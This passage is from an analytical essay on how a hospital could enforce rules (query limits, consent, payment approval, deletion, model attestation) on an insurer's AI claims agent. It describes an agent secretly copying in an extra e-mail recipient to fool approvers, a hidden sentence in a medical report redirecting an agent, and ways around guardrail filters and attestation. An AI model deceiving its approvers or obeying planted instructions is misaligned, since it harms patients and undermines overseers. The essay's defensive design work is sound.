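- Its access to a patient's record ends when the patient withdraws consent.
- A human approves any payment above €1,000.
- The insurer uses a record for one claim only.
- Nobody passes the record on.
- The insurer deletes it after 30 days.
- The agent runs only on a model version that the hospital has approved.

### Queries and consent

The query limit is the easiest rule to enforce, because the hospital's server counts the requests from the insurer's account and refuses the 201st, whatever the runtime's settings are. But the hospital has to define a query carefully, since an agent that gets 50 records per query can collect 10,000 records a day without breaking the rule. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) that an agent with a person's login can collect every record the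 person could reach, whereas a person opens a record and chooses what to take from it. In their design, the data's owner sets the maximum access at a checkpoint outside the agent, and the agent's own policy can only narrow it. Limiting each query to one patient with an open claim would probably protect privacy more than the 200-query limit does.

The server can also stop access when a patient withdraws consent, provided it checks for withdrawals at every request. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested this in a dataspace, a network in which organisations exchange data under machine-readable contracts. When their software checked before each action, it refused the agent 34 milliseconds after a withdrawal. When it reused earlier decisions for up to five seconds to save time, it took about five seconds to refuse the agent and allowed 99 more actions. A third version read the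 contract but not the separate register of withdrawn contracts, and still granted access when the test ended after 30 seconds. Checking every time added about one second to a 50-step task, a delay that a claims department could easily tolerate.

Neither check affects what the agent has already read. The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space has a similar limit. It lets people opt out of having their health records reused for purposes such as research, but the opt-out does not affect permits that the authorities issued earlier.

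### Human approval of payments

Because the agent pays the hospital, the hospital's server can reject any payment above €1,000 that arrives without a valid approval. Deciding what makes an approval valid is harder. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose two conditions: a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. Typing "yes" in the agent's chat window meets neither. European payment rules already contain something like the second condition, because the code a customer enters for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee.

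The hospital could require a claims manager at the insurer to sign the amount, the payee and the claim number with a key on the manager's phone. The hospital would have to specify this itself, because Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the ten agent runtimes they examined produces an approval record an outsider can verify.

The manager also needs accurate information. In one of the study's examples, a user asks an agent to e-mail a report to the user's boss, and the agent secretly copies in another address. The researchers used 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the e-mail when they saw the agent's description, but refused when separate software listed the actual recipients. The study has no data on human approvers.

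A signature shows that somebody approved the payment on the manager's phone, but not that the manager read the request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many requests start to approve them without looking. The hospital might notice an extreme case, such as a manager who signs 400 approvals in an hour, which is one every nine seconds. The hospital can also add up the payments for each claim, so the agent can't avoid the limit by sending €600 twice. But if the insurer has given the phone's key to another program, the signatures will look normal.

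### Purpose, sharing and deletion

The remaining rules about the record mostly concern what happens after the agent has read it.

To limit use to one claim, the server can require a claim number with every request and release only the relevant part of the record. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a short-lived certificate that restricts an agent to the tools the current request justifies, but warns that the certificate proves nothing about later uses of the data. The insurer could still use the diagnosis to price the patient's next policy. The hospital would see nothing unusual, and the patient would see only a higher premium, which could have many causes.

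Software in the runtime can help an insurer that wants to comply. The monitor in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns each tool to a declared purpose, and its test cases include an agent that sends customer data to an analytics service for an undeclared purpose. *Purpose IR* (2026) limits what an agent may keep in reusable memory after a task ends. With attestation, the hospital could check that such software was running and that the agent had no connection to the pricing department, but not whether a pricing analyst had opened the claims file on another computer.

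*System 1 agents* (2026) notes that the vendor of a hosted model receives every request, so a ban on sharing has to exempt the vendor unless the hospital insists on a model that runs on the insurer's computers. The insurer could then block outgoing traffic by default, as a hospital does in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), and attestation could confirm the setting. But a claims agent has to send letters and payments, so the insurer can't block everything. Lee and Lee also leave open how to stop an agent from passing data it lawfully holds to a sub-agent that isn't supposed to have it.

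Deletion is only slightly easier to enforce. Lee and Lee attached an expiry date to the files that an agent's tool calls produced. In seven tests with expired files, all seven remained readable without this control and none with it. The control works only on files it manages, so the hospital would have to rely on a deletion report and an audit for the insurer's backups and the vendor's logs.

### The approved model

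A request to the hospital's server can include the name of the model that generated it, but the insurer's runtime supplies that name. Even an honest operator can be wrong about which model it was. In Lee and Lee's tests, another model answered a few of the requests sent to Claude Fable, and one of the runtimes did not report which model had answered.

Attestation helps more with this rule than with any other if the model runs on protected hardware. Bodea and colleagues' system measures the model's files along with any adapters, small added files that change how the model behaves. The hospital should check the measurement for each claim, because the insurer might change the model after the first check. Nguyen and Husain's simulation checked only once, when a request first entered the system.

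A hosted model runs on the vendor's hardware. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) says hardware attestation is usually unavailable for such models. It suggests rerunning the declared model on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, or using a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output. To rerun the model, the hospital would need the insurer's recordings. The paper also warns that an attested agent can acquire new tools without anyone noticing, so approving the model does not establish what the agent can do.

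The table summarizes the seven rules. The attestation column assumes that the insurer can't attack the hardware, which is more plausible for a machine rented from a cloud company than for one in the insurer's own building.

| Rule | Can the hospital's server enforce it? | Would the hospital see a breach? | What attestation adds | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 queries a day | Yes | Yes, in its own log | Nothing | Not reusing saved records instead of asking again |
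| Access ends with consent | Yes, for new requests | Not if the agent uses a saved copy | Evidence that the runtime discards its copies | Ignoring what the agent or staff have already learned |
| Human approval above €1,000 | Yes, for payments to the hospital | A missing approval, yes; a careless one, rarely | Evidence that the manager saw the true amount and payee | That a person read the request |
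| One claim only | Only by limiting what it releases | Rarely | Evidence of which systems the agent can reach | The insurer's actual purpose |
| No onward sharing | No | Only if a marked copy turns up | Evidence that the runtime blocks other destinations | Copies made outside the runtime |
| Deletion after 30 days | No; it can only refuse new requests | Only through an audit | Evidence that the runtime deletes its own files | Backups, exports and the vendor's logs |
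| Approved model only | No | Rarely | A measurement of the model, if it runs on protected hardware | The vendor's word, if it hosts the model |

### Moving the work to the hospital

The hospital can change several of these answers by sending less. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with sharing records. The *copy problem* is that usually only the law and other people's disapproval limit what a recipient can do with information. The *bundling problem* is that it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. A driving licence, for example, shows a barman the customer's address as well as their age. Similarly, the insurer needs to know whether an operation took place, but the record also contains the patient's psychiatric history.

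One remedy is to remove sensitive fields before sending the record. Lee and Lee tested this with trade documents. When they only told the agent to protect certain fields, those fields reached the model in all 105 test cases, as expected, since nothing had removed them. When software on the data provider's side removed the fields first, they reached the model in none. Removing the fields matters even if the model is well trained. In separate tests, models revealed a protected value in 52 of 895 answers, and 27 of those 52 were refusals that quoted the value.

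But the software could remove only what it could identify. In seven further cases the protected value was somewhere else, such as in ordinary text, and the software failed to remove it every time. Doctors write a lot of ordinary text, so this is a serious weakness for patient records.

It is safer to run the query at the hospital and return only the result. The insurer asks whether the patient had the operation named in the claim on the stated date, and the hospital's server answers "yes". This follows advice from Sandhu and Park in 2003. They wrote that if the provider needs central control over some content, the content has to stay on the server, and the client must never store it in readable form. Four of the seven rules then look quite different:

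| Rule | If the hospital sends the record | If the hospital returns only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One claim only | The insurer can reuse the whole record | The hospital decides which questions belong to the claim; the insurer can reuse only the answers |
| No onward sharing | The model's vendor receives the record | The vendor receives the answer |
| Deletion after 30 days | The insurer must delete the record | The insurer has no record to delete, only the answer |
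| Approved model only | The insurer or its vendor runs the model that reads the record | The hospital runs any model that reads the record |

The query limit becomes more important, because a series of answers can reveal a record that the hospital never sent. If the agent may ask which half of a list contains the diagnosis, it can find one code among 100,000 with 17 answers, using the same search that could uncover a mobile agent's price limit. The hospital therefore has to restrict the kinds of question as well as their number.

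The insurer now has to trust the hospital, which gets paid if the answer is "yes". It lacks what Trask and colleagues call "output verification", a way for the recipient to check how somebody produced a result. An independent auditor could examine a sample of the records behind the answers, but an auditor who sees the records needs supervision too. Trask and colleagues call this the *recursive oversight problem*. If the insurer sent its own program to run at the hospital, the hospital could read the insurer's criteria for paying claims, just as a shop could read a mobile agent's price limit.

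Hospitals can at least run capable models themselves. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that runs an open-weight model with around a trillion parameters on a single machine inside the hospital's closed network. Its developers had not yet connected it to the electronic health record, so the paper does not show how well it would answer an insurer's questions.

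European law will require a similar arrangement for research and other secondary uses of health data. The main parts of the European Union's regulation apply from March 2029. Public bodies will give researchers access to personal records only inside a "secure processing environment", where they must:

- admit only the people named in a permit;
- keep logs of access for at least a year;
- review downloads, so that only non-personal data leaves;
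- delete the data within six months after the permit expires.

An applicant who needs only statistics can send a question and receive an anonymised answer without seeing any records. The duty to delete is much easier to enforce here than at the insurer because it falls on the party that controls the computers. But the regulation does not solve the hospital's problem, because an insurer can't settle one patient's claim with anonymous statistics.

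### What the contract can add

The hospital can put the remaining promises into a contract. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) study organisations whose agents work together under shared rules. They distinguish the agreement that binds the organisations from the infrastructure their agents share. The agreement can require joint tests and set out who pays for mistakes and how to respond to a data leak. It should also define ordinary words, because two organisations' agents may interpret a field such as "authorised" differently.

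In one of the report's examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, realises during negotiations that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent had checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company can't reverse the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. To reduce this risk, a contract between the hospital and the insurer could require the agent to check its authority immediately before each payment, and could allow a period in which either side can cancel.

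Reid and colleagues also recommend that each organisation sign the records of what its agents do. Like a signed deletion report, signed records commit the organisation to its account but do not prove that the account is true.

The report does not examine cases in which the people in charge break the agreement, so most of its controls assume an insurer that wants to comply. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a company that wants to comply can control its own agents. The paper's system limits spending, data and tools, and prevents an agent that delegates work from giving another agent more authority than it has. The system intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that broke the rules, while agents still completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. An insurer could write the hospital's rules into a system like this, but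 it could also remove them.

The law may hold the insurer to terms its agent accepted, even if the insurer had already withdrawn the agent's authority without the hospital knowing. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound at common law to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith, until that person has notice that the authority has been withdrawn. Most countries that use the euro do not follow common law, so the hospital should also write this rule into the contract.

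### Where agents resemble DRM players

The insurer controls the runtime's settings, instructions and logs, as the owner of a personal computer controlled the program that played DVDs. The hospital is in one respect worse off than the film studios, because Johansen's group had to reverse-engineer a software player to find its keys, whereas an agent's settings are meant to be changed. Sandhu and Park thought client-side monitors were weakest on general-purpose computers, where most agent runtimes operate.

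However, changing an insurer's claims system usually involves several employees, whereas a teenager with a computer can act alone. Any of those employees might object or report the change, and it may leave a trail for auditors. This protects fairly well against a careless or dishonest employee, but much less well if management wants the change.

Data that the agent has read is also as easy to copy as a decrypted film, and a diagnosis is much smaller than a film. The hospital can reduce what there is to copy by sending answers instead of records. But Trask and colleagues concede that nobody can ever fully solve the copy problem, and an answer such as "yes, she had the operation" may itself be what the patient wants to keep private.

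### Where agents are easier to control

A DVD contained the whole film, so its owner needed nothing more from the studio. An insurer's claims agent, by contrast, needs new records every day, and the hospital can withhold them if it discovers a breach of the rules. This gives the insurer a continuing reason to comply. But withholding records protects only those the hospital has not yet sent. It may also cost the hospital money, because an insurer that can't read records may stop paying bills.

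The vendor of a hosted model can also slow down or suspend an agent that causes harm, as Chocron and colleagues point out. But the vendor sees only part of what the agent does, and it has no duty to the hospital unless a contract creates one.

The operators are also easier to find than the film studios' customers were, because they are licensed insurers that have signed contracts. Lee and Lee observe that organisations honour duties such as deletion after 30 days because the other side can sue them. They add that an agent can weaken this arrangement, since the process that handles the data may be three delegations away from the company that signed. The hospital can also sue only over a breach it knows about, and it is least likely to learn of breaches of the rules on purpose, sharing and deletion.

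Finally, one dishonest operator does not necessarily expose everybody's data. The DVD's protection failed for all films once a single group had broken it. Suppose a hospital splits records equally among 40 insurers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of misusing all of its records in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. If any breach exposed every record, an average of about a third of the records would be exposed each year. Because each insurer can expose only the records it received, the average is 1 per cent.

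However, the insurers may not be independent. If they all use the same runtime, one flaw could affect many of them, and someone who extracts an attestation key could help others forge their reports. The hospital can limit the damage by giving each insurer its own credentials and only its own customers' records.

### Where agents may be harder to control

DRM rules mostly covered actions that a machine can detect, such as playing or copying a file. "Use for one claim only" restricts the reason for an action, and the insurer could read the same line of a record to settle a claim or to raise a premium. DRM had the same problem with fair use, which no player could identify, and its designers generally responded by blocking the copy. The hospital can similarly replace the purpose with more specific rules that forbid any connection to the pricing system and any memory of the claim after it closes.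 An insurer could follow both rules and still misuse the record, but doing so would take more effort.

An approved agent can also behave badly without anyone altering its code. A DVD player applies the same rules whichever film is in it, but a model's behaviour depends on what it reads, so a sentence hidden in a medical report may cause it to send the report elsewhere. The agent would still pass attestation, because its code has not changed.

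One response is to attest a separate program that checks what the agent does. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) let an agent's developer prove that a particular public filter checked a response, without revealing the agent. The method made responses about 34 per cent slower on average. The filter they used for harmful content caught only 54 per cent of unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer can study the public filter to find ways around it. They therefore warn against treating the proof as evidence that the agent is safe.

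Another response is to check the agent's actions against its task, as Li and colleagues do. The hospital can run this check on its own server and refuse a request for psychiatric notes from an agent working on a broken leg.

With an open-weight model, there is no vendor to keep logs or suspend an account. DRM had no close equivalent, since even a cracked player needed somebody to supply the film. The hospital may still prefer an open-weight model, because one fewer company receives the record. With such a model, the hospital could also run the agent itself, and the insurer would then receive neither the record nor any control over the model that reads it.
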